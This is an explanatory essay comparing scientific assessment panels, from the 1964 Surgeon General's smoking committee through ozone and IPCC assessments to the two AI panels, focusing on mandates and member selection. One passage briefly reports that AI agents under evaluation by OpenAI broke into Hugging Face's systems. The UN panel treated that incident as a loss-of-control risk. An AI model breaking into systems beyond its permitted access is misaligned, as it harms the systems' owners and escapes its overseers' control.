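# Scientific assessment panels and the attempts to build one for AI

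## What an assessment panel does, and the five compared here

A scientific assessment panel is a group of experts who judge the existing evidence on a disputed question, usually about a risk, and report their conclusions jointly. A government or an international organisation appoints the experts and sets the question. The members review published research, assess its strength, and state what conclusions it supports, but they do not run experiments of their own. Governments have used such panels for smoking, the ozone layer and climate change, and since 2023 they have set up two for artificial intelligence.

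According to the US National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), an assessment can establish that an issue matters, settle a scientific question on which a policy depends, demonstrate the benefits of policy options, identify new lines of research and supply technical solutions. Few panels attempt all of this. The National Academies, the Research Council's parent body, call an assessment a "process assessment" if it describes the state of the natural world and the causes of a change in it but leaves out policy options. A practical reason to leave them out is that a panel that does not weigh benefits, costs or attitudes to risk has fewer value judgements to defend, so it can win people's trust more easily.

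An assessment panel reviews existing research, whereas a research project produces new data and a regulator can order people to act. The committee that the US Surgeon General convened on smoking in 1962 produced no new data. Its members reviewed more than 7,000 scientific articles with the help of over 150 consultants, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. The committee concluded that cigarettes were a hazard that warranted "appropriate remedial action", but it named no remedy and had no power to order one. In 1965, Congress required a health warning on every packet.

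A court also weighs evidence, but it does so to decide a dispute between particular parties, and its judgment binds them. It generally has to reach a decision even when the evidence is thin. A panel has no parties before it and can leave a question open.

The signatories of an open letter, unlike the members of a panel, choose themselves, and they usually want something done. A letter with a thousand signatures shows that a thousand people hold an opinion, but it need not include their reasons or the replies of people who declined to sign. In March 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed a letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. He has since chaired or co-chaired both of the AI panels described below, where the job is to set out the evidence, including any against his own view.

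### Three meanings of consensus

When people say that a panel expressed "the scientific consensus", they may mean that its members agreed on a text, that most researchers in the field hold the same view, or that governments and the public accept the conclusion as settled. Any of these can be true without the others.

Smoking is a good case because the scientific findings, the panel's conclusion and the shift in public opinion came years apart. By the 1950s epidemiologists had linked the rise in lung cancer deaths to cigarettes, and pathologists and laboratory scientists had backed them up. In June 1957, more than five years before the Surgeon General's committee first met, Surgeon General Leroy Burney announced the US Public Health Service's official position that the evidence pointed to a causal relationship. Yet in a 1958 Gallup survey, only 44 percent of Americans believed smoking caused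 cancer. By 1968 the figure was 78 percent, according to the National Library of Medicine. The committee's ten members published their joint conclusion in January 1964, between the two surveys. The surveys cannot show how much of the change that conclusion caused, since evidence against smoking kept accumulating through the same decade.

Agreement among the members is the easiest kind to obtain, because whoever picks the members can influence it. It shows what the wider field thinks only to the extent that the members resemble that field. Members can also agree on a sentence that records a disagreement ("researchers differ on whether..."), and in a field as divided as AI that may be the most useful sentence they can write.

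A government can accept a panel without accepting its conclusions. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 by a resolution adopted without a vote. No state objected strongly enough to force one, but states may still reject the panel's findings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) involves governments more than most of these bodies do, because governments approve the summary of each report line by line and so commit themselves to the wording.

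### The five bodies

**The 1964 committee.** Doctors, scientists and the tobacco industry disagreed over whether cigarettes caused disease or were merely associated with it. In June 1961, four private health organisations, including the American Cancer Society, wrote to President Kennedy to ask for a national commission. A year later, Surgeon General Luther Terry announced the Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health. It first met in November 1962 and issued its only report, *Smoking and Health*, on 11 January 1964. The members estimated that the average smoker had nine to ten times a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer, and a heavy smoker at least twenty times.

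**The ozone assessments.** In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth's surface from ultraviolet light. Governments and manufacturers argued over how much damage the gases would do. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and climate, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) organised joint scientific reports. The reports continued after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits the gases, and the treaty's parties use them when they review the limits. The National Research Council attributed the assessments' effectiveness partly to a well-defined mandate and consistent support from the bodies that requested them.

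**The IPCC.** WMO and UNEP set up the IPCC in 1988, when governments wanted a common account of how far human activity was changing the climate and what they could do about it. Its first mandate included recommending response strategies and even elements for a future climate convention, according to *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), a study for a proposed panel on antimicrobial resistance. Today its reports are supposed to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which means they describe evidence and options without recommending a policy. The IPCC's members are governments, but scientists write the reports. A full cycle takes six to seven years, according to *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026) by Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

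**The AI Safety Report.** Researchers disagree about how capable general-purpose AI systems will become, how soon, and how dangerous that would be. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government led 28 countries and the European Union in launching an international report on these questions (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*). Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) introduce in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts kept full discretion over the content.

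**The UN AI panel.** The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much wider subject. The resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), calls for an assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They released their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, under the co-chairs Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety. It also describes what is often called the evidence dilemma: governments need evidence to act well, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

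| Body | Founded | Sponsor | Authors or members | Output | Rhythm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1964 committee | 1962 | US Surgeon General | 10 members | One report | Once |
| Ozone assessments | 1980s | WMO and UNEP | Authors vary by edition | Scientific reports on ozone depletion | Recurring, in step with reviews of the Montreal Protocol |
| IPCC | 1988 | WMO and UNEP | Governments are members; authors vary by report | Assessment reports with a Summary for Policymakers | Cycles of six to seven years |
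| AI Safety Report | 2023 | Governments at the Bletchley summit, led by the UK | More than 100 experts (2026 edition) | Report on general-purpose AI | Yearly |
| UN AI panel | 2025 | UN General Assembly | 40 members | Summary report and thematic briefs | Yearly, with briefs in between |

The UN AI panel has little in common with the IPCC in size, speed or the role of governments, although people often compare the two, as the United Nations University noted in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025). The UN AI panel is closer to the 1964 committee in that both consist of a small, fixed list of named individuals.

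### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Much of the literature on panels relies on a framework from research on environmental policy. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2003) argues that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they make the information credible, salient and legitimate at the same time. A 2002 working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, defines these terms more fully.

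*Credibility* means that an audience regards the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most readers of an assessment cannot check whether it meets that standard, so they rely on proxies, such as who took part, which organisation backed the work, and whether anyone with an interest in the result could have influenced it. Many of a panel's procedures, from conflict-of-interest forms to outside review, exist to supply those proxies.

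*Salience* means that the information bears on a decision the audience faces and arrives in time. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s is the standard example of an assessment that lacked it. The governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity were its main intended readers, but they largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions the assessors had chosen.

*Legitimacy* means that the audience regards the process as fair and attentive to its own values and circumstances. The early IPCC struggled with legitimacy. Its founders had focused on credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, and delegates from developing countries began to ask why so few of the scientists came from countries like theirs.

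All three are judgements, and different people can judge the same report differently. Cash and colleagues give the example of managing an underground aquifer in the American Great Plains. State officials may trust a study by the state geological survey because the survey employs the best geologists in the state and their peers have reviewed the work. Local landowners may distrust the same study because the geologists do not know the conditions on their land, and more peer review would do little to persuade the landowners.

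The framework's main claim is that an assessment that does well on two of the qualities can still fail if it falls below a threshold on the third. The evidence is a collection of case studies. The working paper draws on water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries. *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on eruption warnings, puts the number of case studies behind the 2003 article at more than 30. The working paper's four main cases are mostly continuing arrangements between scientists and local users, which are quite different from a panel that writes a report for governments. Cash and colleagues also do not say where the thresholds lie, and they wrote that they had found no formula for balancing the qualities. Explanations can therefore become circular, because if governments ignore a report, somebody can always say afterwards that it lacked salience.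 The framework is more useful for identifying how a panel might fail than for predicting which panel will succeed.

It also helps show the drawbacks of a design choice. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN AI panel made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, released on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Its subject and timing made the brief highly salient. But governments may make their first decisions about such incidents before the panel's next annual report, which is not due until May 2027.

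Publishing the brief quickly left less time for review. Oweke had pointed out for the Council on Foreign Relations three months earlier that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports. The IPCC's slow cycle, by contrast, leaves room for extensive review of drafts. The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", but in UN usage that label refers to document editing, so it is weak evidence about the science. However, the announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), contains the sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", alongside a more careful statement that the brief does not predict severe loss of control. A government that dislikes the first sentence can reply that the panel wrote it in a hurry. It is not yet clear whether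 any government trusts the brief less for this reason, and the panel may still have been right to publish when it did.

One change can sometimes improve several of these qualities. If a panel dominated by rich countries adds scientists from poorer ones, it may gain knowledge it lacked, ask questions that matter to more governments, and look fairer to all of them.

Writers on the AI panels often reduce the three qualities to two. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes the problem as balancing rigour and legitimacy. Oweke weighs scientific credibility against "political legitimacy", meaning that governments find a panel both representative and responsive to their priorities. His definition merges fairness with relevance, although a panel that looks unfair may need different members and one that answers the wrong question needs a better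 question.

In the version of their proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues recommended dividing the work between two bodies. The UN would run a broad process over several years, with member states deeply involved so that its conclusions would carry political weight. A separate body would keep producing a narrow annual assessment of the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely technical, scientist-led UN process could dilute the content on risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. Two bodies now exist, but the UN body reports every year, its members serve in a personal capacity, and its terms of reference don't provide for government sign-off. This is closer to the design they advised against than to the one they recommended.

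## Who commissions a panel and what question it is given

### Smoking

By the time the Surgeon General's committee first met in November 1962, several groups had already answered its main question. In 1956 the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and two federal research institutes set up a joint study group. After six two-day conferences, the group concluded that cigarette smoking was a cause of lung cancer "beyond reasonable doubt". Britain's Medical Research Council also found a direct causal link in 1957. In 1959 a group of leading American epidemiologists and statisticians reviewed the evidence again. They rejected the idea that scientists must wait for "the last possible piece of evidence" before assessing what they know, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*.

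Surgeon General Burney made two official statements based on this research. In the first, the 1957 announcement mentioned earlier, he called excessive smoking only "one of the causative factors" in lung cancer. *The Surgeon General's first report on smoking and health* (Terry, 1983) dates the announcement to 12 July, while the National Library of Medicine dates it to June. Two years later, in the medical journal article *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959), he called smoking the principal cause of the rise in the disease. He relied mainly on three large studies that recorded people's smoking habits and then counted deaths. Among male British doctors aged 35 and over, the yearly lung cancer death rate was 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers and 166 per 100,000 for those who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day.

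Burney also described the objections. The statistician Joseph Berkson pointed out that the same studies linked smoking to a wide variety of diseases that doctors had never thought shared a cause. He suggested that biases in the data might have produced the links, that non-smokers might be naturally more resistant to disease, or that smoking might make the whole body age faster. Ronald Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, argued that genes influence whether people smoke, so smokers and non-smokers might differ in their inherited risk of cancer. Clarence Little, who spoke for the scientific advisers to the tobacco industry's research committee, doubted that the evidence could establish a simple cause and effect. Burney sided with two groups of "equally prominent authorities" who disagreed with these critics, the joint study group and the Medical Research Council.

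Terry, who succeeded Burney, recalled that even after the second statement the subject "received little scientific and public attention". *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024), an account by members and staff of the 1964 committee, reports that the American Medical Association and the tobacco industry challenged the 1959 statement at once. The companies dismissed the studies as "mere statistics", an objection that many doctors of the period were open to. *Medicine and the Public* reports that in Britain, Ernest Kennaway's research had pointed to cigarettes as early as 1947, but it had little influence because people did not yet accept statistical correlation as an explanation of disease.

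Burney also weakened his article by listing experts on both sides and then choosing between them himself, so a reader who agreed with Fisher could treat it as one official's opinion. He proposed no measures in it. Throughout the 1950s the Public Health Service declined to pursue warning labels or school programmes, so neither the industry nor Congress had a proposal to respond to.

On 1 June 1961 the four health charities sent President Kennedy a letter asking for a commission on smoking. They largely took the medical evidence for granted. They wanted the commission to examine what business, government and voluntary agencies owed to young people, and to recommend ways to protect the public while interfering as little as possible with "the freedom of industry or the happiness of individuals". Within a month the White House declined, saying the president was trying to reduce the number of such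 commissions. The American Cancer Society persisted, and in October its board proposed to release its letters to the press if private contact failed. Surgeon General Luther Terry met the charities in January 1962 and in February sent his superiors a proposal for a committee.

In March the Royal College of Physicians of London, a professional body, published a report on smoking from an inquiry it had set up itself in 1959. Nine specialists concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer and bronchitis and probably contributed to coronary heart disease. They also made seven recommendations to the British government. When Terry sent a more detailed proposal in April, he cited the report, Italy's decision to forbid tobacco advertising, and a request from the US Federal Trade Commission for guidance on cigarette labels.

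Terry's proposal got no answer until 23 May, when a reporter asked Kennedy at a press conference whether he accepted the findings about smoking and what the government should do. Kennedy replied that the subject was sensitive and the stock market was already in enough trouble, and he promised an answer later. On 7 June Terry announced the committee. The National Library of Medicine credits the Royal College's report with prompting the decision, while LeMaistre and colleagues emphasise the reporter's question. The two explanations are compatible, because the report strengthened Terry's case and the question forced the White House to consider it.

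Terry's announcement allowed the committee to make "whatever recommendations may be appropriate", but that mandate lasted less than seven weeks. On 24 July he met the charities, the American Medical Association, several federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the manufacturers' lobbying body. They agreed to split the work into Phase I, which would establish the nature and size of the health hazard, and Phase II, which would recommend action. The participants reasoned that the second phase might need different expertise and that many remedies would fall to agencies outside the health field. The split probably also made it easier for the industry to cooperate, because it could join a study of the facts without accepting that regulation would follow.

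They put off deciding how to organise Phase II, which was to deal with remedies, until Phase I was complete, and there seems never to have been a Phase II committee. The charities had asked mainly about remedies, but the committee's work did not cover them. After the 1964 report, according to the National Library of Medicine, the remedies fell to politicians.

A commissioner can also influence a panel after setting its question. Kennedy had promised Terry that he would allow no political interference, and Terry wrote in 1983 that this promise "was rigidly observed". LeMaistre and colleagues describe an incident that is hard to reconcile with this. In May 1963 James Hundley, Terry's deputy on the committee, told the members to finish quickly or let the Public Health Service complete the report for them. The members threatened to resign together and call a press conference, and Hundley backed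 down. This account depends largely on the recollections of three participants, who considered Hundley's minutes of the meeting deceptive. Nobody on the committee ever asked Terry whether he had known about the ultimatum.

### Ozone

Several national and international bodies separately assessed the threat to the ozone layer in the 1970s and early 1980s, and governments could cite whichever assessment suited them. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons in 1978. Britain and France, which had large manufacturers of the gases, resisted comparable limits.

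The joint assessment of 1985 replaced much of this competition. NASA coordinated it, and the other sponsors included WMO, UNEP, the European Commission and West Germany's research ministry. About 150 scientists contributed. The assessment covered the atmosphere itself: what controls the amount of ozone, how that amount was changing, and what further emissions would do. Once scientists from the main countries had written a common account, a government would have found it harder to dismiss the science as another country's view.

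Governments had little formal say in the early ozone assessments. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) reports that Peter Usher, an adviser to UNEP's director Mostafa Tolba, described them as ad hoc, low-key and driven by scientists, though politically undemocratic. Usher thought this was possible only because politics "caught up with ozone" after the scientists had begun.

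The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then made assessment a treaty obligation. Article 6 requires the parties, the governments that have joined the treaty, to assess its limits on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, the parties convene panels of experts and decide their members and terms of reference. The panels have a year to report.

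Under this arrangement, the governments that ask the question must also use the answer by a known date to make a specific decision. The 1964 committee was not tied to any decision in this way.

The parties at first convened four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and later merged the last two. The science panel reports how much ozone the atmosphere has lost and why. The environmental effects panel examines how the additional ultraviolet light affects human health, crops and ecosystems. The technology and economics panel studies which substitutes exist, how well they work and what they cost. The science panel can therefore report what an old refrigerant does to the ozone layer even if engineers disagree about the price of a new one.

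### Climate

In 1985 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, and agreed that global temperature could rise more in the first half of the next century than ever before in human history. They attended in a personal capacity and came mostly from developed countries. Tolba, who had just seen the first ozone convention signed, wanted a climate treaty next. In July 1986 UNEP, WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental body, created the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Each organisation chose two of its six members.

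The group was independent of governments, but Agrawala found serious flaws in its design. It had no budget or specific mandate, and it did not have to report to the governing bodies of its three sponsors or to national governments. Bert Bolin, a member who later chaired the IPCC, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". Another member obtained money from a private foundation for two workshops in 1987, where participants proposed that policymakers limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objected that the scientific basis for a general threshold was weak, and that deciding how much warming a society should tolerate is a value judgement that scientists were not qualified to make.

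US government agencies could not agree on how to respond to Tolba's call for a treaty. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured a treaty but wanted governments to take part in an assessment first. As a compromise, the United States recommended an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The Department of Energy would get an assessment by government experts, the White House would gain time, and the other two agencies would move closer to a treaty. American officials also wanted to prevent Tolba from controlling climate policy as he had controlled ozone policy.

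WMO's Executive Council adopted the idea in mid-1987, before the two workshops and a year before the hot summer of 1988. The workshops and the heat therefore can't explain its decision, although some accounts credit such events with the IPCC's creation.

Other governments had their own reasons to agree. Any serious response to climate change would affect their energy industries, so the stakes were much higher than with ozone. Bolin also argued that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part. Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, accepts this reason but considers American politics decisive. She notes that no earlier large-scale environmental assessment had been intergovernmental, and that the design probably appealed to the United States because it offered more control over any decision to act. Both motives could operate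 at once, since a government with a seat on the panel had some reason to trust the result and some power to delay it.

Jean Ripert, who chaired the later treaty negotiations, told Agrawala that the intergovernmental design had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. The design has also led many people to regard the summaries as politically negotiated, which has sometimes damaged their credibility.

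The IPCC's first mandate included recommending responses to climate change. The panel set up three working groups, on science, impacts and response strategies, and a US State Department official chaired the third. Skodvin suggests that this third group gave governments a place to argue about policy without disrupting the two scientific groups. In 1990 the UN General Assembly created a separate committee to negotiate a climate treaty, so the IPCC no longer had to be the forum for that debate.

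The rule that reports should be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" fits this narrower role. The IPCC's governing principles require reports to be neutral on policy, but allow authors to deal objectively with the facts that bear on particular policies. Authors can therefore state what meeting a target would require. In 2018, for example, the IPCC reported that holding warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. Authors may also compare the costs and effects of a carbon tax with those of other measures, but they may not tell governments to adopt the tax or to aim for 1.5°C. The rule would have excluded the workshops' limit of 0.1°C per decade and a 1988 Toronto conference's call for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005.

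A report can avoid recommending policy and still contain disputed value judgements. For the IPCC's second assessment, economists estimating the social costs of climate change valued a life at $1.5 million in a rich country and $150,000 in a developing one. The estimate of total damage depended on these values, though they were not policy recommendations. In July 1995 governments did not approve the working group's report, the first time this had happened to an IPCC report.

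### Is a narrow question easier to agree on?

The dispute over the value of a life seems to support the view that panels should keep to narrow factual questions. Agrawala's account of the reasoning is that natural scientists could speak with more authority about the size and causes of climate change than other experts could about its physical impacts, and that statements about economic costs were much more uncertain. If one report covers all of these, the weaker conclusions may reduce confidence in the stronger ones. The 1964 committee is the best example of the narrow approach, since its members could agree that smoking caused lung cancer without agreeing on what the government should do. They first considered covering every use of tobacco along with air pollution, but had to narrow their work because they found that this would take too long.

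However, some groups have agreed on much broader questions. The Royal College's nine specialists agreed on the harm from smoking and on what the government should do about it. The participants in the 1987 climate workshops agreed on a limit to warming. Both groups were fairly small, and neither needed the consent of governments or industry. Their difficulty was in later persuading people who had not taken part. According to LeMaistre and colleagues, the British government took no action on the Royal College's report, despite considerable support in Parliament.

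A narrow question does not guarantee agreement. Phase I was meant to resolve whether smoking caused the disease, and Fisher and Berkson disputed that it did. Two members of the 1964 committee considered resigning over its chapter on cancer.

The claim therefore holds in a limited form. A narrow mandate removes disagreements about values, which more evidence cannot settle, but it leaves disagreements about the evidence. It should help most when a panel needs the consent of parties with conflicting interests. The three historical cases cannot show how large the effect is, because they also differed in the strength of the evidence and the cost of acting on it. In the smoking case, for example, the question was narrow, but the data were also unusually strong.

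Judging by the ozone panels, a broad mandate can work if separate groups handle its separate parts. The IPCC also divides its work among working groups, though governments must approve a summary from each. This division of work is relevant to bodies such as the UN AI panel, whose mandate covers opportunities as well as risks.

A narrow mandate can also leave out the question that people wanted answered, as the health charities found in 1962. They already believed smoking was harmful and had asked how to protect the public from it, but the government offered instead to find out whether it was harmful. In exchange for accepting the narrower question, they got an inquiry that the tobacco industry had helped to set up and that the companies praised as fair.

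## How the members are chosen

### The 1964 committee

At the 24 July 1962 meeting where they split the smoking inquiry into two phases, Terry and the organisations he had invited also agreed who could serve on the committee. The organisations included the American Cancer Society, the American Medical Association and the Tobacco Institute. The committee would have about a dozen members, all skilled at interpreting data in their own fields. No member could represent an organisation or have already taken a strong public position for or against smoking.

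Three days later the organisations pooled their nominations into a list of 155 scientists and doctors. Each organisation, including the Tobacco Institute and the American Cancer Society, could then veto any name without giving a reason, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health*. Eugene Guthrie, who took over as the committee's staff director in 1963, told an interviewer for the LBJ Presidential Library (1990) that both sides could "blackball anyone they wished".

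The industry probably never used its veto. LeMaistre and colleagues report that only five names came off the list, all because they failed to meet the agreed criteria, and cite Peter Hamill, the committee's medical coordinator, as saying that the tobacco representatives had not asked to remove anyone. They may have had little reason to. Donald Shopland, who joined the staff as a teenager, told the Cancer History Project that the rule on public positions "pretty much eliminated" anyone who had done research on smoking and health. Most of the groups that had reviewed the evidence by 1962 had concluded that cigarettes were harmful, so the rule probably excluded more of the industry's critics than its defenders, even though it applied equally to both.

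Terry let Hamill choose from the remaining 150, and Hamill cut the list to 118, then to 69, and finally to the men he wanted. He looked first for people who were still open-minded about smoking, and then for "great working competence", which he distinguished from prestige. He wanted members who could argue a point, think beyond their own speciality and do their share of the work. He also deliberately mixed temperaments, putting "several great dissenters" alongside calmer men. He had required that the tobacco industry's research body be the first to recommend at least one of the members, and it was the first to recommend two.

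Several candidates declined, including Walsh McDermott, whom Hamill had wanted as chairman. Some of the final ten also refused at first, but Hamill persuaded them by passing on Terry's promise of almost unconditional support. Seven of the ten came from the original list. The other three were suggested later, and the organisations that had compiled the list approved them unanimously. Terry and President Kennedy approved Hamill's selection, and Terry announced it on 28 October 1962.

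The ten members were all men, aged 39 to 74. They were two specialists in internal medicine, two pathologists, a surgeon who also worked on genetics, a pharmacologist, an epidemiologist, an organic chemist, a statistician and a bacteriologist who had been dean of Yale's medical school. The National Library of Medicine notes that none came from psychology or the social sciences, although the committee's report has a chapter on the psychological and social aspects of smoking.

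LeMaistre and colleagues write that most members used tobacco in some form, and Guthrie remembered three who practically chain-smoked, though no exact count of the smokers seems to exist. Leonard Schuman, the epidemiologist, smoked a pack and a half a day and said he had agreed to serve because he did not want to believe that smoking caused disease. Critics complained that the Public Health Service had not disqualified tobacco users. But about half of American men smoked at the time, and a finding against cigarettes would have been easier to dismiss as prejudice if it had come from a committee of non-smokers.

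Terry also applied the rule on public positions to the staff. In August 1962 he named Herman Kraybill of the National Cancer Institute as executive director. Kraybill then told a reporter that the evidence "definitely suggests tobacco is a health hazard", and he had to step down before the committee first met. The Tobacco Institute's public relations firm had sent the interview to its clients in a confidential memorandum. This shows that the industry was watching, but not that it demanded his removal. Terry never replaced Kraybill, and Hamill did that job as well as his own until the summer of 1963, when exhaustion and three ruptured discs in his neck forced him to take medical leave.

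### The ozone assessments

In the ozone assessments, scientists choose the authors and governments only suggest names. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), an online version of the WMO report hosted by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), describes this process for the 2022 edition. The four co-chairs who ran that edition came from NOAA, NASA, the University of Cambridge and the University of Rwanda, according to NOAA's *Authors, Contributors, and Reviewers* (2022).

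The co-chairs first considered experts whom the parties to the Montreal Protocol had suggested from their own countries. They then formed a steering committee with a small group of other scientists. The committee proposed authors and reviewers and helped draft an outline. In November 2020 the organisers asked many scientists and policymakers to comment on the outline and suggest more authors. The lead authors were in place by the end of that year, according to NOAA's timeline.

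About 230 scientists from 30 countries wrote or reviewed the 2022 assessment, a narrow spread for a treaty that nearly every country has joined. The parties had asked the panels to closely involve scientists from developing countries and to promote regional and gender balance "to the best of their ability", but set no quota. The spread is probably narrow partly because the research depends on satellites, aircraft and long-running monitoring stations that few countries can afford.

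Scientists from the companies that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could take part in assessing the ozone layer, while the 1964 committee on smoking had no tobacco company employees. Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, then the largest producer of CFCs, served on the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that reported in March 1988 that the ozone layer was thinning. Later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company could hardly dismiss a finding that its own scientist had helped to reach. But it was also developing substitutes, so McFarland's role on the panel alone cannot explain the decision.

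Industry has played a larger part in the treaty's technology and economics panel. Engineers at companies that make or use refrigerants, foams and solvents often know best which substitutes work and what they cost. Their employers may also profit from the panel's findings, since a company with a substitute to sell benefits if the panel finds that a ban is feasible, while a company without one benefits from delay. In 2012 the parties adopted guidelines for this panel on disclosing interests and handling conflicts of interest.

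### The IPCC

Governments play a larger part in choosing the IPCC's authors. Scientists apply to a "national focal point", often an environment ministry or weather service, or are nominated to it by someone else. The focal point assesses the applications and forwards some of them, according to *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, Tandon's (2025) analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Organisations with observer status at the IPCC can also nominate people.

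The Bureau, a group of scientists elected by the member governments, then chooses among the nominees. For the Seventh Assessment Report, which the IPCC plans to complete in 2029, the Bureau members responsible for each of the three working groups drew up lists of authors from the nominations. They presented the lists to the full Bureau in Geneva on 2 July 2025, according to a letter from the IPCC. Governments therefore control much of the pool and elect the people who choose from it, but they do not appoint the authors.

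The IPCC announced in August 2025 that its Bureau had appointed 664 experts from 3,771 nominees. Some will serve as review editors, who check how authors respond to comments, and the rest will be authors. World regions have reserved seats on the Bureau, but author teams have no fixed quotas. Under the IPCC's procedures, the Bureau should aim for a balance of regions, sexes and scientific viewpoints, and mix newcomers with people who have served before.

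The balance has improved since the previous assessment. Women make up 46 percent of the new group, compared with 33 percent of the 721 experts appointed for the Sixth Assessment Report. In the working group on the impacts of climate change, just under 52 percent of the authors are women. The share of experts from developing countries and countries moving to a market economy rose from 44 to 51 percent.

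The IPCC counted authors from 111 countries and Tandon counted 90, apparently because the IPCC went by citizenship and she went by where people work. By her method, 42 percent of the authors work at institutions in the global south (which she defines as Asia without Japan, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand). This is a record for a set of IPCC assessment reports, but well below the half who are citizens of those countries. Of the 59 authors based in Britain, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. A Kenyan at a British university may bring knowledge of Kenya to the report, but appointing that person does less to build expertise at Kenyan institutions than appointing someone who works at one.

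Large gaps remain by either measure. Europe has more than 200 authors and Africa has about 70, while Britain alone has 59. According to Tandon, IPCC scientists have said that researchers from the south can often get nominated more easily through a northern institution. If so, some of the imbalance arises before the Bureau sees any names, and the Bureau can't correct it just by choosing differently.

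A government can also disrupt nominations. In February 2025 President Trump withdrew the United States from an IPCC meeting in China and reportedly ordered federal scientists at NOAA and the US Global Change Research Program to stop work on the assessment. NOAA had eight authors in the previous cycle and has one in the new list, who retired from the agency on 30 April 2025. Even so, 55 authors in the new list work at American institutions, the second-highest total after Britain's. The observer organisations' right to nominate probably helped, because it allows university scientists to be nominated without their government's involvement.

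### Opinions and interests

The organisers of the 1964 committee and of the IPCC had different ideas of what makes an expert unsuitable. The criteria agreed for the committee in 1962 mainly excluded people who had expressed an opinion. They also excluded representatives of organisations, but did not cover research grants, consulting fees or shares.

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, adopted in 2011, applies almost the opposite test. It defines a conflict as a professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Holding a view is not a conflict if the person believes it is correct and does not stand to gain from it. To balance strong opinions, the policy requires a mix of perspectives in the author team. All 664 appointees to the Seventh Assessment went through a conflict-of-interest review.

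The 1962 test would have excluded an epidemiologist who had argued in print that smoking caused cancer but took no money from anyone with a stake in the question, and the IPCC's would have admitted the same person. A chemist who had advised a cigarette company but never spoken publicly about smoking could have passed the 1962 test, though the IPCC's policy would have required the chemist to disclose that work. The chemist might still have been a fair judge, and the epidemiologist might have found it hard to retract a published conclusion. The 1962 test therefore needed another safeguard against financial bias, and the IPCC's needs one against attachment to a published view.

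David Rutstein, a professor of preventive medicine at Harvard, objected to the 1962 test before anyone had joined the committee. In a letter to a White House official, he complained that the selection was turning into "a popularity contest". He argued that almost everyone who had worked on smoking had taken a stand, so the rule would exclude the people who knew most. He wanted the best scientists regardless of their previous statements, and feared that commercial interests would decide what the public heard as fact.

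His prediction about expertise was largely right. Shopland recalled that the members "weren't familiar with the data" and spent their first two meetings working out how to proceed. Terry had hoped for a report in about six months, but it took 14. The delay was only partly due to unfamiliarity. Most members also had full-time university jobs, and the committee had decided to assess the original research itself instead of relying on earlier reviews.

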